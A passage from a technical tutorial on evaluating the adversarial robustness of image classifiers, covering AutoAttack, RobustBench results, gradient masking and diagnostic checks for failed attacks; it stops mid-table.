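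| Robust accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

Attack C looks the weakest, but it is the only one that fools the model on image 4. An evaluator who reported the lowest single column would give 60%, while the same experiments support a figure of 20%.

The fifth step costs less than it seems to. A change that fools the model within a budget of 2/255 is also within a budget of 8/255, so each larger budget needs testing only on the images that are still correct:

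```python
import torch
from autoattack import AutoAttack

def robustness_curve(model, x, y, budgets, norm="Linf"):
    with torch.no_grad():
        alive = model(x).argmax(dim=1) == y
    curve = [(0.0, alive.float().mean().item())]
    for eps in sorted(budgets):
        if alive.any():
            attack = AutoAttack(model, norm=norm, eps=eps, device=x.device)
            x_adv = attack.run_standard_evaluation(x[alive], y[alive], bs=100)
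            with torch.no_grad():
                held = model(x_adv).argmax(dim=1) == y[alive]
            alive[alive.clone()] = held
        curve.append((eps, alive.float().mean().item()))
    return curve
```

The model should be in evaluation mode and should normalise its inputs itself. The accuracy curve can never rise, because once an attack on an image succeeds, that image is no longer counted as correctly classified.

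### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because they found that even papers that tried to follow the published guidelines could evaluate their defences badly. They blamed the need to tune attacks afresh for each defence, so they fixed every setting in advance. The ensemble has four components:

| Component | What it looks for | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | any wrong label within ε | 1 run of 100 steps |
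| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, within ε | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| FAB (fast adaptive boundary), targeted | the smallest change that reaches each of the same nine classes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | any wrong label within ε, by random search without gradients | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

FAB is a minimum-norm attack, so it counts as a success only if the change it finds is no larger than ε. Its untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at each step, which takes too much memory on a dataset with hundreds of classes. The targeted version considers only the boundary between the true class and one other class. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet.

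An image that survives every attack requires 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further forward passes. For a model with 74% robust accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the 7,400 surviving images alone require about 14 million gradient steps and 37 million further forward passes.

The ensemble includes Square Attack because the other three attacks depend on the model's gradients and can fail together when those gradients are useless. Square Attack needs only the model's output scores. It is the random search that did better than Auto-PGD on the classifier with discontinuous output described earlier, which uses a defence called k-winners-take-all. FAB did not fool that model on any image. Square Attack was also the strongest component, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST models in Croce and Hein's main comparison, but on CIFAR-10 it was usually much weaker than the gradient attacks.

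### Fifty published models, attacked again

In 2020 Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from papers at leading conferences. For the 49 deterministic models, they compared the result with the robust accuracy reported in the original paper. AutoAttack's figure was lower for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for eight. For the other model, the original evaluation had used 180 restarts of PGD with 200 steps each, and the two figures differed by 0.03 points.

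Five of the models show how differently the components can perform:

| Model | Original paper | Auto-PGD, CE | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
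| Chan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable, so an evaluator with time for only one attack would do best with it. On every model it came within 12 points of the best component, while the worst shortfalls of the other three were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for the cross-entropy attack. Taking the worst case across the four attacks for each image still helped, and on Wang and Zhang's model it lowered robust accuracy by almost two points compared with the best single attack.

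The new results also changed the ranking of the defences. Wang and Zhang's model was almost 12 points more robust than Mądry and colleagues' according to the original papers, but almost 15 points less robust under AutoAttack. Most of the models that held up well used some variation of adversarial training, and their robustness figures typically fell by only a few points.

Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised models, using a modified version of the ensemble that averages 20 gradients at each step. All nine were less robust than their developers had reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

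### RobustBench and the best current figures

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, grew out of these tests. It ranks more than 120 models and offers over 80 of them as PyTorch networks, so an evaluator can load a published defence with one call to `load_model`. It runs AutoAttack on every entry and also accepts results from stronger attacks. Each entry lists its accuracy under AutoAttack and its "best known" accuracy, the lowest anyone has obtained, which determines its rank. According to the project's instructions, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the leaderboard excludes models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because AutoAttack is less dependable on them.

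In April 2026, a WideResNet-94-16, a very large convolutional network, ranked first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, with 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.68% accuracy without an attack. Its developers used adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images. Mądry and colleagues' model has 44.04% robust accuracy on the same list. An ordinary network's accuracy falls from 94.78% to 0% under attack.

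The list is somewhat out of date. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, studied 186 RobustBench entries and found none newer than 2024. Two papers from 2026 report higher figures on CIFAR-10, but these figures need qualification.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the final layer of the leading network with one that compares an image's features with a typical example of each class. The new model had 76.4% robust accuracy, against 74.1% for the original network in the same test, which used only a quarter of the test images and a shortened attack. The new layer computes its class examples partly from the other images in the batch, so the prediction for an image may change if those other images change.

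Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, trained a network of coupled oscillators without any adversarial examples. Its accuracy was 76.63% under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. However, adversarial images made with PGD on a separate ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy to 70.59%, so that is the figure to compare with other models. Taking the worse result of the two attacks for each image would probably lower it further, but 70.59% is still high for a model trained this way.

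The top model on ImageNet depends on which robust accuracy figure is used. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack alone and puts a Swin-L transformer with the MeanSparse add-on first, at 62.12%. Wang puts another Swin-L, by Xu and colleagues, first on the leaderboard. The rankings probably differ because a stronger attack has lowered the best known robust accuracy of the MeanSparse model, as happened to other MeanSparse models on CIFAR-10.

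| Dataset and budget | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | adversarial, with 300 million synthetic images |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | the same network with Wang's final layer | 91.9% | 76.4%, on 2,500 images | adversarial fine-tuning of the new layer |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Habibi and colleagues' network | 86.81% | 70.59% | no adversarial examples |
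| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12%, AutoAttack only | adversarial, with MeanSparse added |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Xu and colleagues' Swin-L | 78.5% | 58.3%, on 5,000 images | adversarial |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | the same network with Wang's final layer | 78.0% | 60.6%, on 5,000 images | adversarial fine-tuning of the new layer |

At least one published ImageNet model probably beats all of these. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a very large vision transformer, adversarially trained on the DataComp-1B collection of web images, that beat the previous AutoAttack record by 11.4 points. Other results from that time suggest the previous record was just under 60%, so the new model probably reached about 70%. It can't be among the entries Bunzel studied, because the highest figure there is 62.12%.

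Robust models are usually less accurate on unaltered images than normally trained ones. Bunzel compared each RobustBench entry with a normally trained network of the same or a similar design and found an average gap of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. More than half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons used a similar design because no one had published the exact network's accuracy after normal training, but the exact matches alone gave almost the same average, 7.9 points. The ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.9% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 91.0% for the best normally trained model.

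### Cutting the cost

The full procedure is too slow for many research groups, but some ways of shortening it don't make the result less accurate. An evaluator can run the fastest attack first and try the next one only on images that haven't yet fooled the model, because a later attack can't change the result for an image that already has.

To reduce computation, Wang tested 2,500 of the 10,000 images in each CIFAR test set, cut the white-box attacks from 100 steps to 40, and dropped FAB, which he considered too weak to matter for these models. The first two changes alone leave about a tenth of the gradient work. He estimates that these changes make his figures about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's.

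Using fewer images adds random error, which is easy to calculate. If a fraction p of n randomly chosen images survive, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For a robust accuracy of 74.1%:

| Images | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±12.1 points |
| 1,024 | ±2.7 points |
| 2,500 | ±1.7 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.2 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points |

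These intervals describe how well the sample represents all images of the same kind. For predicting only the result on the 10,000-image test set, the interval for 2,500 images shrinks to ±1.5 points, because the sample already includes a quarter of the set. Wang's results for four original CIFAR-10 networks differ from RobustBench's by between −0.03 and +0.61 points. Chance alone could explain differences of that size, so they can't confirm his estimate of 0.5.

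Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than these intervals suggest. Wang's gain of 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 is a net gain of about 58 images. If the old and new models gave different results on d images, chance would typically produce a net difference of about √d, and rarely more than twice that. Chance could therefore plausibly explain a difference of 58 only if d were more than about 870, over a third of the sample. Two versions of the same network are unlikely to disagree that often, so the gain in this test is probably not due to chance. One of Wang's gains on CIFAR-100 was 0.4 points, or ten images, which could easily be chance because it would take only about 26 disagreements.

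The same reasoning applies to quick demonstrations. In an example on the RobustBench package page, a model has 58% accuracy under PGD and 54% under Auto-PGD. The example uses 50 images, so the difference is two images.

An evaluator with limited computing time should cut the number of images first, because weakening the attack is riskier. A small sample can make the model look more or less robust than it is, but the evaluator can calculate the likely size of the error. Using fewer steps or fewer attacks always makes the model look more robust, and the evaluator can't tell by how much without running the full attack. For example, dropping FAB changes almost nothing for most adversarially trained networks, but FAB was the strongest component on Wang and Zhang's model in the 2020 tests.

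Testing fewer images can also free up compute to measure robustness at more budgets. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, ran AutoAttack at several budgets on 1,024 validation images.

### One norm at one budget

Each leaderboard figure describes one norm at one budget, and conclusions can depend heavily on that choice. Torp and colleagues found that defences that made it harder to reconstruct the training photographs of face-recognition models also made the models easier to attack. For each percentage point reduction in successful reconstructions, robust accuracy fell by 0.31 to 5.4 points, depending on the perturbation budget.

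Robustness under one norm doesn't guarantee robustness under another, because each threat model allows changes that the other forbids. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255, the L-infinity budget, produces a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.74, more than three times RobustBench's L2 budget of 0.5. But an attacker with that L2 budget can change a single value by about 127 brightness levels, while the L-infinity budget allows only eight.

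Dai and colleagues measured how much this matters in *MultiRobustBench* (2023) by testing 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in total. The attacks included norm-bounded changes, spatial distortions and colour changes. Newer defences had improved average robustness across the attacks, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst attack. This is possible because an attacker steers the model away from the right answer.

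That result depends partly on which attacks the benchmark includes, since a strong enough distortion will defeat any classifier. The gap between average and worst-case performance is still informative. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, also found a gap when testing RobustBench models under several norms, with worst-case robustness 23.5 points below the average. A developer who trains and tests against a single norm would not notice such a gap.

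### Can a fixed test stay reliable?

RobustBench gives practical reasons for its narrow, fixed test. Adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, take a long time to develop, and each one is different, so their results are hard to compare. RobustBench argues that AutoAttack is accurate enough for most models if the leaderboard restricts what kinds of model may enter.

Its own CIFAR-10 list largely supports this for conventional adversarial training. For several models trained this way, the developers had already run AutoAttack together with another strong attack that targets many classes. The combined results were at most 0.13 points lower than AutoAttack's alone.

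The usual objection to a shared test is that developers end up tuning their defences to it, even without any dishonesty. A developer who tries 20 versions of a defence and publishes the one with the best AutoAttack score will favour versions with weaknesses that AutoAttack misses. Attacks can be overfitted too. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) warn in *RobustBench* that researchers had tested new attacks so often on the same few models by Mądry and colleagues that some attacks may suit those models especially well.

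The strongest evidence for the objection comes from components that developers add to a network that is already robust. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list and RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list include four cases in which someone later used a stronger attack:

| Add-on and original network | Original network | With add-on, under AutoAttack | With add-on, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
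| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, all four add-ons seemed to improve the network by 1 to 5 points. Under the stronger attacks, all four models scored slightly below the network without the add-on. The original networks may not have faced equally strong attacks, so the small losses may not be real, but the table gives no reason to believe the add-ons help. Much of the stronger attack on the Neural ODE model consisted of making adversarial images on the original network and trying them on the new one.

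Wang's 76.4% is another gain of about two points from an add-on to the leading network. He anticipated the problem and attacked his model with Square Attack and through two stand-ins, one of which was the original final layer. That is a more careful test than AutoAttack alone, but Wang chose the attacks on his own defence. Until other researchers have tried to break the model, 73.71% is the safer figure to cite as the best on CIFAR-10.

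## How can an evaluator tell a failed attack from a robust model?

A failed attack and a robust model both leave the label correct, so an evaluator has to test the attack itself to tell them apart. A 2025 study of ballot scanners found that this is necessary even for undefended models, after ordinary networks seemed to resist standard attacks.

### Ballot classifiers that only looked robust

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained six classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Their attacker is a compromised printing company that adds faint noise to empty bubbles so that the scanner counts them as votes. The attack doesn't need to succeed often. In one of their examples, a candidate leads by two percentage points and 12% of ballots leave the race blank. If every ballot carries the noise, the trailing candidate can win even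 when the classifier's true robust accuracy is 90%, meaning that the noise fools the scanner 10% of the time.

They attacked 1,000 correctly classified bubbles per model with Auto-PGD, once with the cross-entropy loss and once with the difference between the two logits, since DLR needs at least three classes. Each network had one version trained on clear-cut bubbles (Gray-B) and another trained on the same bubbles plus 423,703 artificial borderline marks (Gray-C). Some of the robust accuracies were:

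| Network and training data | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, Gray-C | cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, Gray-C | logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, Gray-C | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, Gray-C | logit difference | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
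| ResNet-20, Gray-B | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, Gray-B | logit difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |

At a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace an empty bubble with a completely filled one, so the true robust accuracy must be zero. Measured accuracy under the cross-entropy attack was still 64.4% for one ResNet-20 and 100% for the other.

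The two ResNet-20 models had the same fault but very different robustness. The Gray-C model failed on every image at 4/255 once the attack used a better loss. The Gray-B model withstood both attacks at 8/255, so it may be robust there. When an attack fails because its gradient is useless, an evaluator can't conclude from it whether the model is robust.

The digital results don't carry over directly to printed pages. After printing and scanning, noise with a budget of 16/255 fooled a linear model on every empty bubble, the CaiT transformer on 86%, and the Gray-C ResNet-20 on only about 4%.

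### How the gradient became exactly zero

Mahmood and colleagues traced the fault to rounding. For one borderline mark, ResNet-20's logits were 49.218 for the true class and −48.582 for the other. The gap is 97.8, so the softmax gives the other class a probability of e^(−97.8), or about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The true class's probability differs from 1 by the same amount, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1.

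The loss's derivative with respect to the true class's logit, p_y − 1, is therefore exactly zero. The derivative for the other class is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but 32-bit floating-point numbers keep their full precision only down to about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. They can represent smaller values less precisely, down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, but fast routines often replace these with zero, and small factors from earlier layers can shrink them further. In this case the whole input gradient was zero, so the attack had no direction to follow.

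A similar-looking mark had logits of 18.516 and −18.059, a gap of 36.6 that gives the other class a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. The true class's derivative still rounds to zero, but the other class's derivative stays nonzero, so a sign step can use it.

By the same arithmetic, a rule of thumb for any two-class model is that cross-entropy gradients may vanish once the logits differ by about 87 and will vanish past about 104. In 64-bit arithmetic, they would be at risk only from a gap of about 700, but Mahmood and colleagues did not test this. A random start is not a reliable fix, because the gradient can still be zero at the new starting point.

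At the first step of PGD, the gradient was zero on all 1,000 bubbles for the Gray-B ResNet-20 and on 179 (17.9%) for the Gray-C version. The Gray-C share is close to the 16.8% of bubbles that survived the cross-entropy attack on that model at 4/255. More bubbles survived at larger budgets, probably because Auto-PGD's first step is twice the budget and moved more images into flat regions.

Mahmood and colleagues believe nobody had previously seen this problem in undefended classifiers, but the neural networks in the 2013 experiments on malicious PDF files had much the same problem.

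### Five warning signs

Researchers call this gradient masking: adversarial examples exist, but the model's gradients don't help an attacker find them. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the way a defence is built. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found the problem in seven. They list five signs that an evaluator can look for:

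- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a poor local optimum.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** An attacker who knows the weights can ignore them and run the black-box attack, so knowing more should never hurt. If it seems to, the gradients are misleading the attack.
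- **An unbounded attack fails on some inputs.** With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker can turn the input into one that the model assigns to another class.
- **Random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack misses.** Random guesses rarely succeed when there are many features. If 100,000 or so random points include an adversarial example, a working gradient attack should have found one too.
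- **A larger budget doesn't increase success.** Every change that fits a small budget also fits a larger one, so robust accuracy should never rise with ε.

The ballot results show two of these signs. Cross-entropy attacks with an unlimited budget failed, and the Gray-C ResNet-20 seemed to become almost four times as robust when the budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255.

RobustBench automatically compares black-box and white-box attacks, and flags an entry when Square Attack gives a lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks in AutoAttack. This check would catch the k-winners-take-all defence. It would also flag Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, where the two-point gap suggests mild masking but doesn't overturn the result.

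Athalye and colleagues warn that a model can have masked gradients without showing any of these signs. Square Attack, for example, may fail for reasons unrelated to gradient masking. However, Mądry and colleagues had already run all of these tests on their adversarial training, and Athalye's team found no sign of obfuscated gradients in it and could not reduce its claimed robustness.

### Six indicators that point to a repair

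The warning signs can show that something is wrong without showing what to fix. Pintor and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, designed six automatic checks and matched each one to a likely remedy:

| Indicator | Triggers when | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the input gradient is all zeros, or computing it raises an error | use a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass (BPDA) |
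| Unstable predictions | the loss varies by 10% or more very close to the input | average gradients over random draws (EOT) |
| Silent success | the attack found an adversarial example but returned a different point that fails | return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | the best loss is still improving by 1% or more near the end | take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | the result fools the surrogate but not the target | include every part of the target in the attack |
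| Unconstrained attack failure | an attack with no budget limit fails | change the loss |

A surrogate is a model that the attacker uses in place of the target because it is easier to differentiate. An evaluator who removes an awkward preprocessing step and attacks the rest of the network is using a surrogate, perhaps without realising it.

Two of the indicators need a formula. For unstable predictions, the evaluator computes the loss L₀ at the input and the losses L₁ to L₁₀₀ at 100 random points nearby:

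V = min(1, average of |L₀ − L_i| / |L₀|)

The threshold is V = 0.1. Pintor and colleagues found averages of 0.41 and 1.00 for two defences with noisy gradients, and at most about 0.03 for every other model, so thresholds up to 0.3 would have worked equally well. The paper's main text and pseudocode differ on how far away the random points lie, so anyone repeating the check has to choose. The main text specifies an L2 distance of up to 0.001, but the pseudocode shifts every pixel by up to 0.0005, which moves a CIFAR-10 image about 16 times as far.

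For incomplete optimisation, let B_t be the best loss found in the first t of n steps. The indicator measures how much of the total improvement came in the last ten steps:

D = |B_n − B_(n−10)| / (max B − min B)

The threshold is D = 0.01. An attack with only ten steps triggers the indicator whenever it makes any progress, because its last ten steps are the whole run. Even so, a ten-step attack usually deserves suspicion.

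Pintor and colleagues first look for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on ten images, which avoids wasting time attacking the whole test set with a useless gradient. They then run the attack and check for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If the attack still fails, they run it without a budget limit on ten images.

The silent success indicator revealed the error mentioned earlier, in which PGD returns its last point instead of its best. *Indicators of Attack Failure* reports this error in Foolbox 3.3.3, CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. AutoAttack has a related problem when evaluators run it on a surrogate model. If it can't fool the surrogate, it returns the original image, although a perturbed image might have fooled the target.

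### Seven defences before and after repair

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each and then applied the remedies. They also ran Auto-PGD, to see whether a better automatic attack would have been enough:

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
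| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with a gradient-distorting layer | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection, a detector | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

With 100 images, differences of a few points mean little, but the drops from the first column to the last are far too large to be due to chance.

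Auto-PGD fixed some evaluations without anyone having to diagnose why the original attack failed. The original attack on the diverse ensemble had only ten steps, and Auto-PGD reduced the ensemble's robust accuracy to zero by running for longer with a better step size. On other defences, its success depended on the loss. DLR broke defensive distillation, where cross-entropy failed completely, but it left the *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* detector with 68% robust accuracy, compared with 3% under cross-entropy. On deep neural rejection, the model's scores become nearly equal far from the training data, which makes the denominator of DLR tiny and the loss no longer useful.

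The JPEG compression defence shows why evaluators should check for transfer failure. Its developers could not differentiate through the compression, so they used DeepFool to attack the network without it, as a surrogate. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, and compression can easily move the image back across. When Pintor and colleagues repeated this evaluation, 78% of the images fooled the surrogate but not the defended model. They then attacked the full system with approximate gradients and an objective that kept raising the model's confidence in the wrong label.

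For k-winners-take-all, the repaired attack averaged each gradient over 2,000 noisy copies of the image. Two indicators of attack failure still triggered, so the robust accuracy of 9% is probably too high as well.

The indicators did not trigger on an undefended network with 0% robust accuracy or an adversarially trained one with 48%, which suggests that they don't flag everything. They also apply outside image classification. In an evaluation of MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware, the attack had discarded successful results for 12% of the files.

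Reported robustness can be correct even when an indicator is triggered. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD without a budget limit on six more image models, five of them from RobustBench or papers listed there. It failed on at least two of ten images for every model, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. However, other strong attacks have barely lowered AutoAttack's figures for several conventionally trained models on RobustBench. An attack can fail at a very large budget, where its steps are also very large, and still work well at 8/255.

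An attack may have failed even if it triggers none of the failure indicators. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators with software tests, which find known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has none.

### Comparing the gradient with the loss

An evaluator can check a gradient directly by moving the input slightly and measuring how the loss changes. If v is a direction of length 1 and η is a small distance, then a correct gradient should satisfy

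∇L(x)·v ≈ (L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)) / 2η

PyTorch's `gradcheck` does this one feature at a time, which is slow for images. For an attack, the most important direction is the gradient's own, along which the slope should equal the gradient's L2 length. This function returns both numbers for each image and reuses `l2_norm` from the PGD code:

```python
def slope_check(model, x, y, eta):
    def loss(t):
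        return F.cross_entropy(model(t), y, reduction="none")
    x = x.detach().clone().requires_grad_(True)
    grad, = torch.autograd.grad(loss(x).sum(), x)
    size = l2_norm(grad)
    v = grad / size.clamp(min=1e-12)
    with torch.no_grad():
        slope = (loss(x + eta * v) - loss(x - eta * v)) / (2 * eta)
    return size.flatten(), slope
```

On the three-feature classifier with η = 0.01, both numbers are 0.84. If the model uses randomness, the evaluator should fix the random seed so that both sides of the comparison use the same draw.

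The choice of η determines which faults the check can find. With a very small η it misses rounding, as `gradcheck` does, but a larger η can reveal it. Suppose the three-feature classifier rounds each feature to one decimal place. Moving each feature by 0.2 in the direction that lowers the margin gives a margin of −0.15, and moving it 0.2 the other way gives 1.25. The slope is then −3.5 per unit, the same as without rounding, which shows that autograd's zero gradient is useless. Evaluators should therefore try values of η close to the attack's step size as well as very small ones. When the gradient is zero, they must also choose a direction themselves, for example towards an image of another class.

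Even then, the check can miss the ballot networks' problem. When the logits differ by 97.8, the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero and stays there after a modest move in any direction. The zero gradient is therefore correct for this loss, even though the loss gives the attack no information. Running the check on the logit difference as well would show that the model's output does change.

### Planting an adversarial example

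All these checks leave one doubt: when an attack fails on a particular image, there may be nothing for it to find. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* removes that doubt by building a classifier that is certain to have adversarial examples. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) calls this a binarization test, because the new classifier has only two classes. For each test image, the evaluator:

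1. keeps the model's feature extractor, which is everything before its final linear layer;
2. draws random points inside the perturbation budget and others on its edge;
3. fits a new linear layer that puts the image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in the other;
4. runs the attack on the new classifier, starting from the original image.

The edge points are adversarial examples by construction, so if the attack finds none, the attack has failed. The evaluator also runs a random search on the same classifier. If the random search succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the planted examples were too easy to find and the test shows little about the attack.

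Suppose an attack finds a planted adversarial example for 60 of 100 images, while random search finds one for only five. The attack is much better than guessing, but it missed examples that were known to exist for the other 40 images. If the original model has 50% robust accuracy under the same attack, many of the images on which the attack failed may still have adversarial examples.

Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so an attack must fool both the detector and the classifier. For these defences, the evaluator runs the test twice, the second time with the detector's decision reversed. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

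The test replaces the model's final layer, so it can't reveal faults that depend on that layer. The ballot networks, for example, lost their gradients because their logits were very large. A new final layer might produce smaller logits, and the attack would then pass the test but still fail on the original network. An evaluator who also runs the zero-gradient check would catch this fault.

### Auto-ART's screening before the attack

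Auto-ART, the framework that Talluri published in 2026, tries to detect masking before an evaluator spends time on a full set of attacks. It computes three signals and flags a model when at least two exceed their thresholds:

- the average L2 length of the input gradient, with a threshold of 0.1;
- the difference between white-box and black-box results, with a threshold of 0.15;
- the gradient's sensitivity to small random noise, with a threshold of 0.1.

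Auto-ART also calculates a Robustness Diagnostic Index from the features in the network's second-to-last layer. The index is (d_between − d_within)/d_between, limited to values between 0 and 1, where d_between is the average distance between the centres of different classes and d_within is the average distance from an image to its own class's centre. Calculating the index takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to run AutoAttack. The two methods ranked ten RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 similarly, with a Kendall's τ correlation of 0.82.

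Talluri reports that the screen detected 11 of 12 set-ups known to have masked gradients (92%). Talluri chose the threshold for gradient length using the same 12 set-ups, so this rate is weak evidence of how often the screen would work on new ones. Without the gradient-length signal, detection fell to 67%.

That signal also misses the most obvious kind of masking, because it flags gradients that are too long and the gradients of the Gray-B ballot network were all zero. Small random noise would probably leave them at zero, so only the comparison with a black-box attack could raise an alarm, and the screen requires two alarms.

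A long gradient may mean only that the loss is steep and the model is easy to attack. Of the ten RobustBench models, the signal flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy, 60.27% and 43.21%. Masking makes a model look more robust than it is, so low measured robustness isn't evidence of masking, although Talluri regards these models' low accuracy as consistent with unreliable gradients. Auto-ART's index may help an evaluator decide which models to test first, but a model that passes the screen still needs a full evaluation.

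### What a recent defence established by passing

Developers now often report such checks alongside a new defence. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) describe small filters, drawn at random from a set of four, that alter an image before it reaches an ordinary classifier. They trained the filters so that their gradients point in different directions, to keep an attack on one filter from working on the others. To rule out masking, they measured the gradients of a defended image transformer, ViT-B/16, and compared them with finite differences.

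The median gradient length was 1.67, so the gradients had not vanished. For the finite differences, Guesmi and Shafique used ten random directions per image and reported median errors between 0.005 and 0.008. They took these small errors as evidence that the gradients were informative.

The errors are small only because the slopes are small. If the images had the usual 224 × 224 pixels and three colours, each had 150,528 values. A random direction is then almost at right angles to the gradient, and the typical slope along it is 1.67/√150,528, or about 0.004. Replacing the gradient with zeros would therefore have given an error of about 0.004, no worse than the reported error. The slope along the gradient itself should be 1.67, so an error of 0.005 there would have been good evidence that the gradient was correct.

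Guesmi and Shafique also plotted the loss on a small square around an image and found it smooth. The square extends 3/255 in two random directions of length 1, so it reaches an L2 distance of about 0.012 along each. An attack with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 can move the image an L2 distance of about 6.1, roughly 500 times as far. Smoothness so close to the image is therefore very weak evidence that the loss is smooth where the attack searches.

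Their attack results are more informative than either check. On the defended ResNet-v2 with ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was:

| Attack | Takes the filters into account? | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | no | 76.19% |
| VMI-FGSM, designed to transfer between models | no | 53.44% |
| PGD with EOT and BPDA | yes | 60.19% |
| PGD with EOT | yes | 53.78% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | yes | 50.12% |

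Guesmi and Shafique highlight a robust accuracy of 60.19%, but their table supports an upper bound of 50.12%. Taking the worst result for each image across all the attacks might lower that bound further. The filters are differentiable, so BPDA isn't needed here. Treating each filter as if it left the image unchanged discards useful information and weakens the attack.

VMI-FGSM did slightly better than PGD, even though it made no use of the filters and PGD was run with full information about them. An attacker who knows about the defence can always run VMI-FGSM too, so the PGD attack was using its extra information poorly. It passed the gradient checks despite being weak. This doesn't show that DRIFT fails, since even 50% would be a substantial result for a network whose own weights stayed fixed.

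Building a defence from differentiable parts isn't a guarantee either. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, designed a module called A3 that rescales a network's internal activations. They deliberately avoided the kind of selection used in k-winners-take-all, to reduce the risk of obfuscated gradients. More PGD steps did lower A3's robust accuracy, as they should, but the size of its benefit depended heavily on the attack. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

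| Version | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
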